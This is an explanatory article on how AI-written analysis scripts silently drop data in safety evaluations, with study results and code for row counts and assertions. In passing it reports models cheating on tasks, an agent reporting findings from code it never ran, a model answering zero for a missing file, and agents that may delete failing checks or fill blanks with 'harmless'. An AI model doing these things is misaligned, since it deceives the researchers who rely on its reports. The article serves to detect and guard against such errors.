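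Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data on several long tasks that were especially informative about the time horizon. If the model tends to cheat on tasks that it can't solve honestly, discarding those runs also makes it look more capable, just as leaving out crashes on hard tasks does. Counting every cheating run as a failure can make the model look less capable, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a way to cheat.

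METR published all three estimates and considered none of them a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors, based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. If an analysis script had silently dropped the runs marked as cheating, readers would have seen only the 71-hour estimate, which is more than six times the figure under METR's standard rule.

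## How often do language models write analyses that lose data silently?

Researchers who test language models as data analysts often find silent errors. But they mostly count wrong answers of every kind, and lost data is only one possible cause. Their tasks also come from business, science and medicine, so the error rates don't transfer directly to a script that computes a harmful-response rate. None of the tests described below measured row loss in safety-evaluation scripts.

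### Silent errors across 1,054 tasks

The largest count comes from Yan and colleagues. They ran DS-STAR, an agent that repeatedly checks its plan against the results of its code, on three benchmarks. KramaBench has 104 questions about large, mixed collections of files in fields such as astronomy and law. DA-Code has 500 tasks in data cleaning, machine learning and exploratory analysis, and DABStep has 450 questions about financial data. DS-STAR scored zero on 580 runs, and 405 of those were silent errors. These 405 errors made up 38% of all 1,054 tasks, a useful figure for someone who doesn't yet know whether an answer is right.

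Yan and colleagues then built RADAR, a system that limits the agent to eight types of operation, such as loading a table or running an SQL query. RADAR records what each operation returned, including row counts, and checks the agent's next step against these records. Suppose the agent filters for the country "United States". If RADAR has a complete list of the column's values and finds only "USA" and "Canada", it rejects the filter and returns the list to the agent. If RADAR has only a preview of the column, it lets the filter run, because "United States" may appear further down.

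| | DS-STAR | RADAR |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tasks | 1,054 | 1,054 |
| No result delivered | 84 | 24 |
| Silent errors | 405 | 289 |
| Silent errors as a share of delivered results | 41.8% | 28.1% |
| Wrong scope or selection | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| Wrong transformation | 12.4% | 3.7% |

The last two rows are also shares of delivered results. The audit's other three categories are wrong calculation, wrong output, and fabricated or unsupported data, and each silent error has one main category. Lost data could fall into several categories. Reading only the successful logs would probably count as wrong scope, a join with mismatched keys as a wrong transformation, and an average that skips blanks as a wrong calculation. But the same categories include errors that lose no rows, such as choosing the wrong column. The audit also covered only runs that scored zero, so it excludes any script that dropped rows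 but still got the right answer.

RADAR made 116 fewer silent errors than DS-STAR. Most of the improvement came from wrong transformations, which the published rates imply fell from about 120 to 38. Errors of scope or selection fell only from about 171 to 161. This makes sense because software can detect a join that has no pairing rule, but it can't determine from the data alone whether the user wanted to include interrupted runs. RADAR leaves that kind of interpretation to the language model.

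Automatic checks can miss losses like the agent's missing year of data. Its inner join ran normally and returned rows. RADAR has a rule for joins that return no rows, which shows the agent the keys involved and lets it decide whether the empty result is correct. That rule wouldn't apply here or in the invented evaluation, where the join kept 905 of B's 930 replies. With RADAR, the missing year showed up when the agent inspected its data and RADAR recorded the output, which then guided the repair.

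Yan and colleagues also tested RADAR with parts removed. Silent errors rose from 289 to 377 without the runtime checks and the repairs that depend on them. They rose to 409, about as many as DS-STAR made, without the component that finds relevant parts of the files and shows them to the agent before the analysis begins. Showing the agent the data first therefore helped at least as much as the runtime checks and repairs.

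These counts all come from one fairly cheap model, DeepSeek‑V4‑Flash. Yan and colleagues tried two other models on KramaBench but reported only their scores, costs and running times. DS-STAR still scored only 0.530 out of 1 with GPT‑5.6 Luna, up from 0.484, so the failures weren't unique to DeepSeek's model.

The tasks may also be harder than computing a rate from logs. DS-STAR answered 86.1% of DABStep's easy questions correctly but only 22.8% of the hard ones, which make up 84% of the benchmark. On KramaBench, DS-STAR also had to find the right files, and its score rose from 0.484 to 0.580 when it was given them. A researcher who had just run an evaluation would normally provide the files. A simple analysis script would probably fail less often than the overall figures suggest, though messy logs could make the task hard.

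### Empty results reported as answers

A script can also lose every record it was meant to count and report the total as zero. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in commercial APIs, which let one program request data from another. In one service, a search for people at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people when the job level was entered as "vp" and none when it was entered as "vice_president". The service reported success both times, so an agent that used the second term had no direct way to tell that its search had failed.

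Twelve language models then answered ordinary questions with the help of such services. In the full test, a model could see the response and search again, for up to four turns. Of 192 attempts, 94 ended with a response that contained no rows:

| What happened after the empty response | Share of the 94 attempts |
|---|---:|
| The model told the user that no matching records existed | 41% |
| It did so without any caveat | 28% |
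| It invented a figure | 12% |
| It had tried a different search value before answering | 12% |
| It recovered a result with rows | 0% |

The cases in the second row are also counted in the first. Li and colleagues treat a retry as a sign that the model detected the problem, so their detection rate is 12%. Most answers included some caveat, which is better than presenting zero as a fact. But a caveat leaves the user to solve the problem, and the user has less information than the model about how the search was done.

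Li and colleagues deliberately chose search fields with incomplete documentation, so the figure of 94 out of 192 doesn't estimate how often searches fail in normal use. The models also had little chance of recovering, because they could only guess at synonyms and their guesses didn't include the accepted terms. Li and colleagues disclose an affiliation with Monid, the company whose service they used to reach the APIs.

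The same thing can happen when a script searches an experiment tracker for runs tagged "cyber" but the correct tag is "cybersecurity". The search returns no runs, so a count of harmful responses is zero, which looks like an excellent safety result. An average would be blank, so the researcher would be more likely to notice the problem.

Services can also ignore a filter that they don't recognize. In the people search, writing the company size as "51-200" instead of "51,200" returned 160,884 people, the same number as leaving the filter out. A script that received this response would have too many records instead of too few. After two searches for "engineering" found nothing, one model removed the filter and received more than 42 million records.

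Sometimes a model finds that data are missing and returns zero anyway. *TrustDABench* (2026) describes a question about the overlap between two personnel lists, one of which the testers had removed. Qwen3.6‑27B confirmed that the file was missing, wrote code that printed an overlap of zero in that case, and gave "0" as its answer. The correct response was to name the missing file and decline to compute the overlap. This is a single illustrative case, but a script that treats a missing file of harmfulness verdicts as empty would likewise report no harmful responses.

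### Results based on part of the data

Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025) report a clearer case of lost data in *VIDEE*. They ran ten sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on 2,000 news articles. In one session, the task was to find the main people and organisations in the articles and analyse the sentiment towards them. Before looking for names, the agent joined all the articles into one text and cut it off after a million characters. Only the first 500–700 articles remained, so the analysis lost roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of its data.

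In another session, the agent ran a demonstration script on only 50 articles, used its output in place of the full analysis, and declared the task complete. In three of the six sessions that required several linked steps, it reported findings from code it had never run. Checking the number of rows inside the script wouldn't have caught this, because the script had not processed any rows. There were only ten sessions, which is too few for a reliable rate, and they used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is now an old model.

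*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on repeating a published analysis of treatment for an eye disease. One part of the analysis should have included 5,978 eyes, so the model's row counts could be compared with a correct one. Some runs received only general aims, and others received a detailed plan. The study used three versions of Claude (Chat, Code and Cowork), which differ in how independently the model can work.

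| Instructions | Version | Runs with 5,978 eyes | Runs with fewer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| General aims | Chat | 0 | 3 |
| General aims | Code | 0 | 3 |
| General aims | Cowork | 2 | 1 |
| Detailed plan | Chat | 3 | 0 |
| Detailed plan | Code | 3 | 0 |
| Detailed plan | Cowork | 1 | 1 |

Seven of the nine runs with general aims included only 5,794 of the 5,978 eyes they should have. The other 184 (3.1%) lay exactly on a boundary in the selection rule, and the code excluded them because it used a strict inequality, such as "greater than" instead of "greater than or equal to". With the detailed plan, one Cowork run failed completely. According to the text, all the other runs reached the correct number, but the study's table lists 5,809 for one of them.

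The eyes lost from the analysis barely affected the estimated median time to good vision, which was 2.03–2.04 years across the runs. But a 3.1% loss could reverse the two-point difference in harmful-response rate between models A and B in the invented evaluation.

The model's written summaries matched the output of its code in nearly all runs, so they repeated the error without revealing it. To notice the error, a reader who saw 5,794 would need to know that the number should have been 5,978. The model could recall the correct figure when the researchers asked it about the published study in separate sessions, but in the analysis sessions it reported the number from its code without correcting it. One summary also described results from a rerun without mentioning that the original script had crashed.

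Models given the same task can exclude different data. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) gave six models a task based on twelve yearly files of government appointments in New Brunswick, Canada. They tested each model with two ways of prompting and four temperature settings, which control the randomness of its output, and ran each of the 48 configurations ten times. Some models left out whole files or interpreted the years differently. The models also handled appointments with no organisation name differently, which changed which records entered the final regression.

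The output files almost always had the right columns and plausible values, so checking their format would not have revealed these differences. Cui and Alexander compared the results with one human analysis and counted a result as matching only if it was identical after rounding. This measure doesn't distinguish lost records from other differences, and they stress that a different result isn't necessarily wrong. Most runs, like the human analysis, found no statistically significant relationship.

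Missing values can cause errors even when no row disappears. In *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026), which tested openly available models on preparing data from a long-running survey, Ministral 3 14B labelled some missing incomes as "1", an ordinary income category, instead of "-1", the code for "no answer". The script gave no warning, and only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct data revealed the mistake.

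### Why do models write such code?

The best-supported explanation is that the instructions don't specify which data to exclude. In the eye study, a detailed plan removed the boundary error from all but one of the completed runs. Li and colleagues found a larger effect when they added the accepted search values to an API's machine-readable description. For one field, failures fell from 88 of 88 attempts to 0 of 89.

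Clearer instructions don't prevent every error. The plan in the eye study also excluded the number of injections from a regression and gave the reason, but the completed runs included it anyway. The researchers suggest that models copy visible patterns more reliably than they carry out deliberate omissions. If that is right, "divide by the number of planned runs" may work better than "don't drop runs without a verdict". The study didn't test this, and its example involves a variable rather than a group of rows.

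Models may also have learned habits from tutorials. Introductory examples often delete incomplete rows near the start because the blanks distract from the lesson. A model that has seen many such examples could add the same line to an evaluation script, where the blanks may be refusals or unreadable verdicts. The same boundary error appeared in all six Chat and Code runs, which is consistent with a learned default. But we can't tell from this where the default came from, and the wording of the task could also have produced the error.

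A third explanation is that training rewards code that runs. Suppose a developer rewards a model whenever its program finishes and passes tests. The model would lose the reward if its script stopped to ask about a malformed record, but could still earn it if the script skipped the record. If the tests check only the final answer, lost rows affect the reward only when they change that answer. This could encourage models to write broad `try`/`except` blocks and default values that hide missing data.

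The explanation is plausible and fits the agent that returned zero for a missing file. But a model might also return zero because the user asked for a number, and none of these studies compared models trained with different rewards. Cui and Alexander point out that retrying until the tests pass is reasonable in software engineering. In data analysis, however, a researcher may run the script only once and may have no correct answer to test it against.

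The eye-study runs suggest that a model can leave out a check even when it knows how to write it. In the original runs, the model didn't check the statistical assumptions behind its regressions. When the researchers later asked it to, it ran the relevant tests in 17 of 18 runs. These weren't tests for lost rows, so they are only indirect evidence about silent data loss.

### Evidence that models can handle data well

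Some models made no errors that affected the final analysis. In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, the data prepared by Gemma 4 31B, the best model in the test, gave exactly the same coefficients as the correct data in all six regressions. But these regressions covered only a few variables, and identical coefficients don't guarantee that every cell in the dataset was correct.

Agents can also repair silent errors when alerted to them. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to average a measure of magnetic activity from three files, each with 8,760 hourly readings. The files had no column names, so pandas used the first reading in each file as the column name. The join then ran without an error but returned 260 times as many rows as it should have. An automatic check for tables that grow more than fivefold caught the problem on a small sample, and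 the agent's next attempt was correct.

This worked much better than the retries in *SilentProbe* because the agent received a description of the error and a hint about how to fix it. However, the developers chose to highlight this case, so it doesn't give a success rate. A limit on growth also wouldn't detect a join that silently removed some rows.

In another *TrustDABench* case, GLM‑5.2 noticed conflicting carbon dioxide readings for the same moment but didn't resolve them. It reasoned that all the values were numeric and none were missing, and mistakenly kept all 856 rows in its regression. Dutta and Moharir likewise list omitted exclusion filters among the silent failures of data agents, so a model that never drops data wouldn't be reliable either.

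### Are language models worse than human analysts?

On KramaBench, human experts scored 0.768 overall, while the agents DS-STAR and RADAR, both using DeepSeek‑V4‑Flash, scored 0.484 and 0.723. The experts did much better than RADAR on the biomedical questions (1.000 against 0.667) but worse on those about wildfires (0.662 against 0.809). Yan and colleagues don't report how many of the human errors were silent, so we can't tell from these scores whether people lose data silently less often than the agents. An expert who couldn't find a file might have said so instead of guessing, or might have made the same kind of unnoticed mistake.

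Human analysts disagree about data preparation. Cui and Alexander cite a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't. They also cite another study's warning that publications probably wouldn't report many of the choices that cause such differences.

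Faulty exclusions may be harder to detect when language models repeat the same mistake. Suppose one team computes a harmful-response rate with a model's script, and a second team checks the rate by asking the same model for a new script. If both scripts use the same faulty selection rule, the two rates will match, just as the six Chat and Code runs in the eye study all ended up with 5,794 eyes. Cui and Alexander recommend repeating an analysis several times and using models from at least two providers. This is a sensible way to find choices that vary between models, but it won't catch an error they all share.

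## How do row counts and assertions expose the loss?

The script in the invented evaluation finished without an error, and its two percentages look ordinary. To find out that the script lost 170 runs, the researcher has to compare the number of runs at each step with the number she planned. She can do this by eye with a row-count table, which shows how many of each model's runs enter and leave each step. She can also write the comparison into the script as an assertion, a line of code that stops the script when a stated condition is false.

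### The row-count table

| Step | A: runs left | A: lost | B: runs left | B: lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Planned | 1,000 | | 1,000 | |
| The evaluation finished | 995 | 5 | 960 | 40 |
| The reply survived `dropna()` | 990 | 5 | 930 | 30 |
| The join found a verdict | 990 | 0 | 905 | 25 |
| The script could read the verdict | 980 | 10 | 850 | 55 |
| Coverage | 98.0% | | 85.0% | |

Coverage is the share of planned runs that contribute to the reported score. A few lines of pandas produce the counts:

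```python
steps = {}
def record(step, df):
    steps[step] = df.groupby("model", dropna=False).size()

record("planned", planned)       # then once after each step of the script
pd.DataFrame(steps).T.fillna(0).astype(int)
```

The counts in the middle of the table depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the script deleted the empty replies last, and all of them had readable verdicts. A's counts would then be 1,000, 995, 995, 985 and 980, and B's would be 1,000, 960, 935, 880 and 850. The totals don't change. If a run has two problems, such as an empty reply and an unreadable verdict, its loss appears under whichever step comes first, and fixing that step alone wouldn't restore the run.

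### Where the expected number comes from

The first row of the table has to come from the experiment's configuration, which lists the models and requests before any of them run:

```python
key = ["model", "item"]
planned = pd.MultiIndex.from_product(
    [config["models"], config["items"]], names=key).to_frame(index=False)
# 2 models x 1,000 requests = 2,000 planned runs
```

A row-count check can miss lost data if it takes its expected count from the first table the script loads. In this script, that table has only 1,955 rows because the "success" filter has already left out 45 crashed runs, so comparing later steps with 1,955 would never reveal them.

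Third Bit's guide to code from language models recommends comparing row counts with a total from an independent source. In its example, a command counts the lines of the original file and subtracts one for the header. This works for a table of penguin data but not for a CSV file of model replies, because a reply with three paragraphs takes up several lines. The file may also be incomplete before the script reads it, so even a correct row count can be lower than the number of planned runs.

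A script can also compare sample counts across models. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026) includes a worked example that removes incomplete runs, then checks that each combination of model and evaluation has the same number of samples. In the invented evaluation, this check would have caught the difference between 995 and 960, but it would have missed the loss if each model had crashed on 40 samples.

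The example database has 1,247 transcripts from four models. That number isn't divisible by four, so either the models took different sets of evaluations or some transcripts are missing. A table of planned and actual counts would show which.

The expected count sometimes changes for good reasons. If the researcher finds 12 faulty requests and removes them, she should lower the expected count to 988 and record why. The check then still works for the other requests.

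### Counts for each model and condition

Over both models, the script kept 1,830 of 2,000 runs, or 91.5%. This figure does not show that B lost more than seven times as many runs as A. If the evaluation has several conditions, separate totals for each model can also hide uneven losses between conditions.

Suppose models E and F each receive 500 plain requests and 500 with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to get around a model's safety training. Both models comply with 2% of the plain requests and 20% of the jailbreaks, so the correct rate is 11% for each. The script loses 100 of E's jailbreak runs and 100 of F's plain runs, all at random:

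| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain runs left | 500 | 400 |
| Jailbreak runs left | 400 | 500 |
| Total runs left | 900 | 900 |
| Reported harmful-response rate | 10.0% | 12.0% |

The two models are equally safe, but their scores differ because their losses were distributed differently across conditions. Only the counts by condition show this, since the totals match.

### Assertions for the script

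An assertion can check the count in every cell, meaning every combination of model and condition. The invented evaluation has a single condition, so there are two cells:

```python
EXPECTED = {"A": 1000, "B": 1000}
counts = runs.groupby("model", dropna=False).size().to_dict()
assert counts == EXPECTED, f"expected {EXPECTED}, found {counts}"
```

After the "success" filter, this check stops the script with the message "expected {'A': 1000, 'B': 1000}, found {'A': 995, 'B': 960}". The check also fails if a model is missing or a run has no model name.

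A second check makes sure that no run appears twice:

```python
repeated = runs.duplicated(key, keep=False)
assert not repeated.any(), f"{repeated.sum()} rows share a key"
```

Neither check identifies the lost runs. An anti-join does, by listing the planned runs that have no match in the final table:

```python
lost = planned.merge(runs[key], on=key, how="left_anti")
# 170 runs: 20 of A's and 150 of B's
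```

In SQL, `NOT EXISTS` does the same job:

```sql
SELECT p.model, p.item FROM planned p
WHERE NOT EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM runs r
                  WHERE r.model = p.model AND r.item = p.item);
```

`NOT IN` is risky here, because one missing item number in the runs table would make it look as if nothing was lost.

The number of missing values needs its own limit, and the script should check it before `dropna()` removes the evidence:

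```python
blank = runs["verdict"].isna().groupby(runs["model"]).mean()
assert (blank <= 0.02).all(), f"no verdict: {blank.round(3).to_dict()}"
# A: 1.0%, B: 6.1%, so the script stops
```

The limit should be small compared with the difference the evaluation has to detect. The reported rates of A and B are only two points apart, so a limit of 2% is too loose for this comparison, even though it happens to catch B.

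Third Bit suggests another test for blanks: computing a mean twice, once with the built-in function and once as the sum divided by the number of rows. In the earlier example with 40 blank verdicts, the results were 10.0% and 9.2%, so the difference would reveal the blanks. One of its exercises, however, divides the sum by the number of non-missing rows, which gives the same result as the built-in function however many values are missing.

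When a script reports results by topic, the groups should add up to the whole table:

```python
by_topic = runs.groupby("topic").size()
assert by_topic.sum() == len(runs), "some runs have no topic"
```

This check would have caught the 70 requests without a topic label that `groupby` dropped in an earlier example. Third Bit also recommends checking that fractions sum to 1, but that is a weaker test because the shares from `value_counts` add up to 1 even when it has left out rows.

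### Why merge validation doesn't find unmatched runs

The pandas merge function has an argument called `validate`, which sounds as if it would check the whole join. It only checks whether keys are unique:

```python
runs = replies.merge(verdicts, on=key, validate="one_to_one")
# model B: 930 -> 905 runs, with no error
```

B's 25 lost replies have unique keys, and so do the verdicts, so the merge passes the uniqueness check. According to the pandas documentation, this check runs before the merge, when pandas has not yet determined which rows match. The check is still worth using to catch duplicate verdicts.

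To find unmatched rows, the script needs the `indicator` option, which adds a column called `_merge` with the origin of each row:

```python
m = replies.merge(verdicts, on=key, how="left", indicator=True)
m["_merge"].value_counts()
# both 1,895     left_only 25     right_only 0
```

*Validating a merge*, a tutorial on combining tables in pandas, treats the `indicator` option as a second test, separate from the one for unique keys. The option is only useful if the join keeps unmatched rows, because with the default inner join, `_merge` is "both" in every row.

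An anti-join in each direction can also reveal why the rows didn't match. The list of replies without a verdict contains keys such as "item-412", and the list of verdicts without a reply contains "item-0412". Anyone comparing the two lists will probably notice the missing zero.

A left join from the table of planned runs is a good way to keep every run, but it means a row-count check always passes, even when verdicts are missing. As in Peng's example, the script also has to check for missing values, here by counting the rows that have a verdict.

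R users can make the join itself raise an error. dplyr has an argument called `unmatched`, which by default drops unmatched rows but can stop the script instead:

```r
runs <- inner_join(replies, verdicts, by = c("model", "item"),
                   unmatched = c("error", "drop"),
                   relationship = "one-to-one")
```

This join stops with an error if any reply lacks a verdict, but it allows verdicts without a reply, which is useful if the verdicts file covers more runs than the current analysis. The error message in dplyr's *join rows*, part of the package's source code, is "Each row of `x` must have a match in `y`", followed by the number of one unmatched row. The researcher needs an anti-join to list the rest.

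With `left_join`, `unmatched = "error"` doesn't catch missing verdicts. It checks only for rows that the join would drop, and a left join keeps every row of the first table. If the grader skipped 25 replies, the join would finish without an error and leave 25 blank verdicts. Setting `relationship = "one-to-one"` doesn't help either, because it requires at most one match per row and so accepts rows with no match.

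Two add-on packages automate some of this work. The R package tidylog prints a message after each dplyr step with the number of rows it removed, and for joins it also prints how many rows had no match. These messages provide most of a row-count table, but they don't break the counts down by model, and they help only if somebody reads them. The Python library pandera checks a table against a schema, a description of the columns and the values they may contain. A schema that permits only the verdicts "harmful" and "harmless" would accept B's 850 rows, because all of them have a valid verdict, so the analyst has to add a check on the number of rows. pandera also has an option, `drop_invalid_rows`, that deletes rows that fail the schema instead of raising an error, so a script that uses it can lose data that way too.

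### Testing the checks with planted rows

A check that has never failed may be working on clean data, or it may be broken. The researcher can find out by planting runs with known faults and confirming that the script reports each one. Here she adds four runs of an imaginary model called "planted" to the input files:

```python
planted_replies = pd.DataFrame({
    "model": "planted",
    "item":  ["item-0001", "item-0002", "item-3", "item-0004"],
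    "reply": ["No.", None, "No.", "No."]})
planted_verdicts = pd.DataFrame({
    "model": "planted",
    "item":  ["item-0001", "item-0002", "item-0003", "item-0004"],
    "grader_text": ["Verdict: harmful", "Verdict: harmless",
                    "Verdict: harmless", "Verdict: partly harmful"]})
```

Of the four planted runs, one is complete, one has a missing reply, one has a key in the wrong format, and one has a verdict the script can't read. If the grader gives numbers instead of words, she should also plant a missing score. The row-count table should show the planted model's four runs falling to three after `dropna()`, two after the join, and one after the script reads the verdicts. A separate model name keeps the planted runs out of the real scores.

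The test can also expose errors that don't remove rows. The earlier code that looks for "harmful" anywhere in the grader's text would classify "Verdict: partly harmful" as harmful and keep the run, so the planted model would end with two runs instead of one.

It is best to write the planted rows into the actual files, because adding them to the tables in memory skips the step that loads the CSV, where pandas turns the reply "N/A" into a missing value. The planted rows can include an "N/A" reply that the script should keep. Testing the "success" filter requires a planted log file with the status "error".

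Third Bit recommends a related test: generate a whole synthetic dataset with a known answer and confirm that the analysis recovers it. The guide warns that the data must be realistically noisy, since a script that mishandles blanks will give the right answer on a table without any. Both tests cover only the faults somebody thought to include. They would have missed the restart that changed the format of B's item numbers unless someone had planted a mismatched key.

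### Reading the lost runs

Somebody has to read the lost runs to find out whether they were more harmful than the others, because row counts can't show this. Dubois and colleagues recommend looking at raw transcripts before building any automated analysis, and note that people often rush or skip this step.

When there are too many transcripts to read, a reviewer can choose some deliberately instead of relying only on a random sample. The selection might include runs with error messages, runs that reached a token limit, and runs from each category of score. The reviewer can also oversample small but important groups, such as the 170 lost runs here. A random sample of 60 from all 2,000 planned runs would contain only about five of them.

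If the `lost` table has a column for the step at which each run disappeared, the researcher can take up to ten from each group:

```python
to_read = (lost.sample(frac=1, random_state=0)
               .groupby(["model", "step"]).head(10))
# 20 of A's runs and 40 of B's
```

She would probably find about seven harmful replies among the ten of B's runs with unreadable verdicts, and at most one among the ten with mismatched item numbers. Ten replies are too few for a precise rate. But since only 6% of B's counted replies were harmful, seven out of ten would be strong evidence that the script didn't lose those runs at random.

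For long transcripts, Dubois and colleagues suggest reading the start and end of some runs, or about five turns on either side of the relevant moment. An agent's last few actions before a crash may show whether it was close to completing a dangerous task. The guide also recommends that people who label transcripts to check an automated tool ideally not know what result the researcher expects. The same precaution makes sense for lost runs, because a reader who knows that a reply came from B, and that B is expected to be safer, may judge it more leniently.

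In one example, agents scored unexpectedly low on a set of hacking challenges. Researchers who read the transcripts found that some agents had declined to take key steps or had stopped halfway. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found only a few of these cases, because models refuse in many different ways. A language model then sorted the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. It categorized 99.0% of 400 test samples correctly.

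A language model could sort lost runs in the same way, but it might fail on the ones that matter most. Dubois and colleagues warn that such tools sometimes refuse to analyse the content. Another model is most likely to have trouble with the 55 replies that B's grader couldn't handle, so a person should read at least some of them.

The order of the steps also matters. In the worked example, the team filtered out incomplete runs while preparing the database, before anyone explored the transcripts. A crashed run that never enters the database can't be sampled, so the researcher should keep the excluded runs somewhere.

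### Monitors that watch for sudden changes

*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* describes ADP-MA, a system in which language models write data-processing code and a separate program checks the results. After each piece of code runs, this monitor compares the new table with the previous one and applies fixed rules. It doesn't use a language model, so it adds only 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to tasks that take 16 to 37 seconds on average.

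The monitor is separate from the model that writes the code because that model may not detect faults in its own results. The merged table of magnetic-activity readings, for example, had plausible column names, but the monitor flagged its 260-fold growth and a rise of 45 percentage points in the share of missing values in the key column.

These rules are good at finding disasters, but they would not have helped with the invented evaluation:

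| Change in the table | Warning | Critical | Largest change for B in one step |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Rows lost | 30% | 90% | 6.1% |
| Rows gained | 500% | None | 0% |
| Increase in missing values | 20 points | None | 6.1 points |

B lost 15% of its runs over four steps, and no step came close to triggering a warning. A script could lose 29% of its rows at each of four steps, leaving only about a quarter of them, without triggering a warning.

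The limits are loose because ADP-MA handles all kinds of data work. Turning 10,000 sales into 12 monthly totals removes nearly every row, and the monitor shouldn't flag that as an error. The developer tuned the limits on 30 tasks to balance missed errors against false alarms. An evaluation can use a much stricter rule, since every planned run should still have a row until the script computes the final average.

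ADP-MA also has such a rule. Before a step runs, the system can specify that its output must have the same number of rows as its input, or fewer, or more. Requiring the same number would reveal the loss of the 25 replies that B dropped in the join. But a language model writes these specifications, and if it treats row loss as normal for an inner join, it may specify fewer rows, and the check would then miss the loss.

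The paper doesn't report how many errors the monitor caught across its 556 tasks, and its ablation tests removed other components but not the monitor. The evidence for RADAR's checks is stronger because silent errors increased when Yan and colleagues removed them.

### Assertions that can't fail

Some assertions look useful but pass whatever the data contain:

| Assertion | Why it always passes |
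|---|---|
| `len(raw) == len(clean) + dropped`, after `dropped = len(raw) - len(clean)` | The script defined `dropped` to make the two sides equal |
| `(m["_merge"] == "both").all()`, after an inner join | An inner join returns only matched rows |
| `runs["rating"].between(1, 10).all()`, on an empty table | No row breaks the rule, because there are no rows |
| `assert (len(runs) == 2000, "runs missing")` | The brackets create a pair of values, which Python always treats as true |

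Python prints a warning about the last mistake but still runs the script.

The subtraction mistake is easy to make. Third Bit gives three assertions that a language model might write for a script that cleans a dataset of penguins. The assertions check that the original rows equal the kept rows plus `rows_dropped`, that no column has gained missing values, and that the set of species hasn't changed. The example doesn't show how `rows_dropped` is calculated. The guide suggests testing the checks by removing all the Gentoo penguins and confirming that the species assertion fails. The script reaches that assertion only if the row count check passes first, as it would if `rows_dropped` were calculated by subtracting the kept rows from the original rows. In that case, a bug that removed 100 of the 124 Gentoo penguins would pass all three checks.

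The script should count the rows it drops at each step, by reason, and compare the total with the number it was meant to drop. Adding rows that should make an assertion fail will also show whether it can fail.

### Checks that disappear

A failed assertion normally stops the script, so an agent told to get the script running may treat the assertion as a bug. It could delete the line, change the expected 1,000 to 960, or put the code inside a `try`/`except` block. `except Exception` also catches failed assertions, so if a check failed inside the earlier loop that skips bad records, the loop would skip another record. It is unclear how often models weaken data checks in these ways, but the researcher can easily guard against it by keeping the checks in a separate program that the agent can't edit and running it herself on the script's output.

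Python can also turn assertions off. According to the Python reference, the option `-O`, which asks for optimised code, produces no code at all for assertions. The environment variable `PYTHONOPTIMIZE=1` has the same effect, so a setting on a shared server could disable every check without any change to the script. In *Does anyone use `-O` or `-OO` or `PYTHONOPTIMIZE=1` in their deployments?*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, one participant warns that some programmers use assertions where they should use if-statements. Few people run analysis scripts with this option, but the safer version costs only one more line:

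```python
if counts != EXPECTED:
    raise ValueError(f"expected {EXPECTED}, found {counts}")
```

### Errors that counting misses

A row count can miss lost runs if duplicates replace them, as in the earlier join that lost 20 replies and repeated 20 others. If the table has 2,000 rows, no key occurs twice, and every key is on the list of planned runs, then all 2,000 planned runs must be there. Any one of these checks alone can pass while runs are missing.

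Even a complete set of runs can contain wrong values. In 18 of ADP-MA's failures on a set of 105 tasks, the data used numbers such as 9999.99 to mark missing measurements, and the code averaged them as real measurements. No rows were missing and no cells were blank. An evaluation can have the same problem if a grader's software writes 99 when it has no rating. If 490 ratings average 2.0 and ten others are 99, the reported mean is 3.9. A check on the permitted range, such as `runs["rating"].between(1, 10).all()`, catches both the 99s and any missing ratings.

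A range check doesn't help when the wrong value is a permitted one. Suppose an agent finds that the script stops because some runs have no verdict, and adds this line:

```python
runs["verdict"] = runs["verdict"].fillna("harmless")
```

If the table includes every planned run, each model now has 1,000 rows, unique keys and no missing verdicts. B's harmful-response rate is 5.1%, the lowest value it could have. To detect the change, the researcher has to compare the verdicts in the table with the grader's original text, at least for a sample of runs. The same comparison can reveal verdicts attached to the wrong replies, which can't be detected by counting rows.

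### Asking a model to write the checks

Language models can write most of this code, but they need to know what each table should contain. Third Bit contrasts a vague request to combine two tables with one that names the tables and the key, states that every row of the first table must appear in the result, and asks the model to explain its choice of join. For the invented evaluation, the instructions might be:

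```text
planned.csv lists every planned run by model and item. Don't edit it.
Attach the replies and verdicts to it with left joins.
After each step, print how many runs of each model are still usable.
Save every unusable run to lost.csv, with the step and the reason.
Print the denominator next to every rate.
Raise an error if scored and lost runs don't add up to planned.csv.
If a check fails, show me the result. Don't change the check or fill in values.
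```

Most of these lines tell the model what to do instead of what to avoid, because the eye-disease study suggested that models are less reliable at deliberately leaving things out. The researcher should still read the script and run it on planted rows, since a model can follow the instructions yet write a check that always passes.

The model that writes the script shouldn't set the expected counts. If it was given only the 960 finished runs in B's logs, it may reasonably treat 960 as the right number and write an assertion that confirms it. Asking the same model to review the script may not help, because it could make the same assumption. The person who launched the evaluation knows it had 1,000 requests and can record that number before anyone sees a score.

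In a larger team, someone other than the analyst should preferably set the expected number of runs in advance. An analyst who finds 850 runs where she expected 1,000 can come up with plausible reasons why the other 150 never counted, especially if she likes the score. If a colleague set the number, she has to explain the difference to someone else.

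## What should be done with lost runs once they are found?

The researcher in the invented evaluation now has a list of 170 lost runs and knows which step lost each one. She should recover as many as she can before choosing a rule for handling the rest, because any such rule involves guessing what their results would have been.

### Recovering lost runs

The table shows the harmful-response rate after each repair, starting with the repair that takes the least work. The rates are for a case where the grader had already judged the replies the script dropped.

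| Repair | A: coverage | A: rate | B: coverage | B: rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 98.0% | 8.0% | 85.0% | 6.0% |
| Correct the item numbers | 98.0% | 8.0% | 87.5% | 6.1% |
| Reload the replies, keeping "N/A" and empty text | 98.5% | 7.9% | 90.5% | 6.1% |
| Re-parse or regrade the unreadable verdicts | 99.5% | 8.1% | 96.0% | 9.9% |
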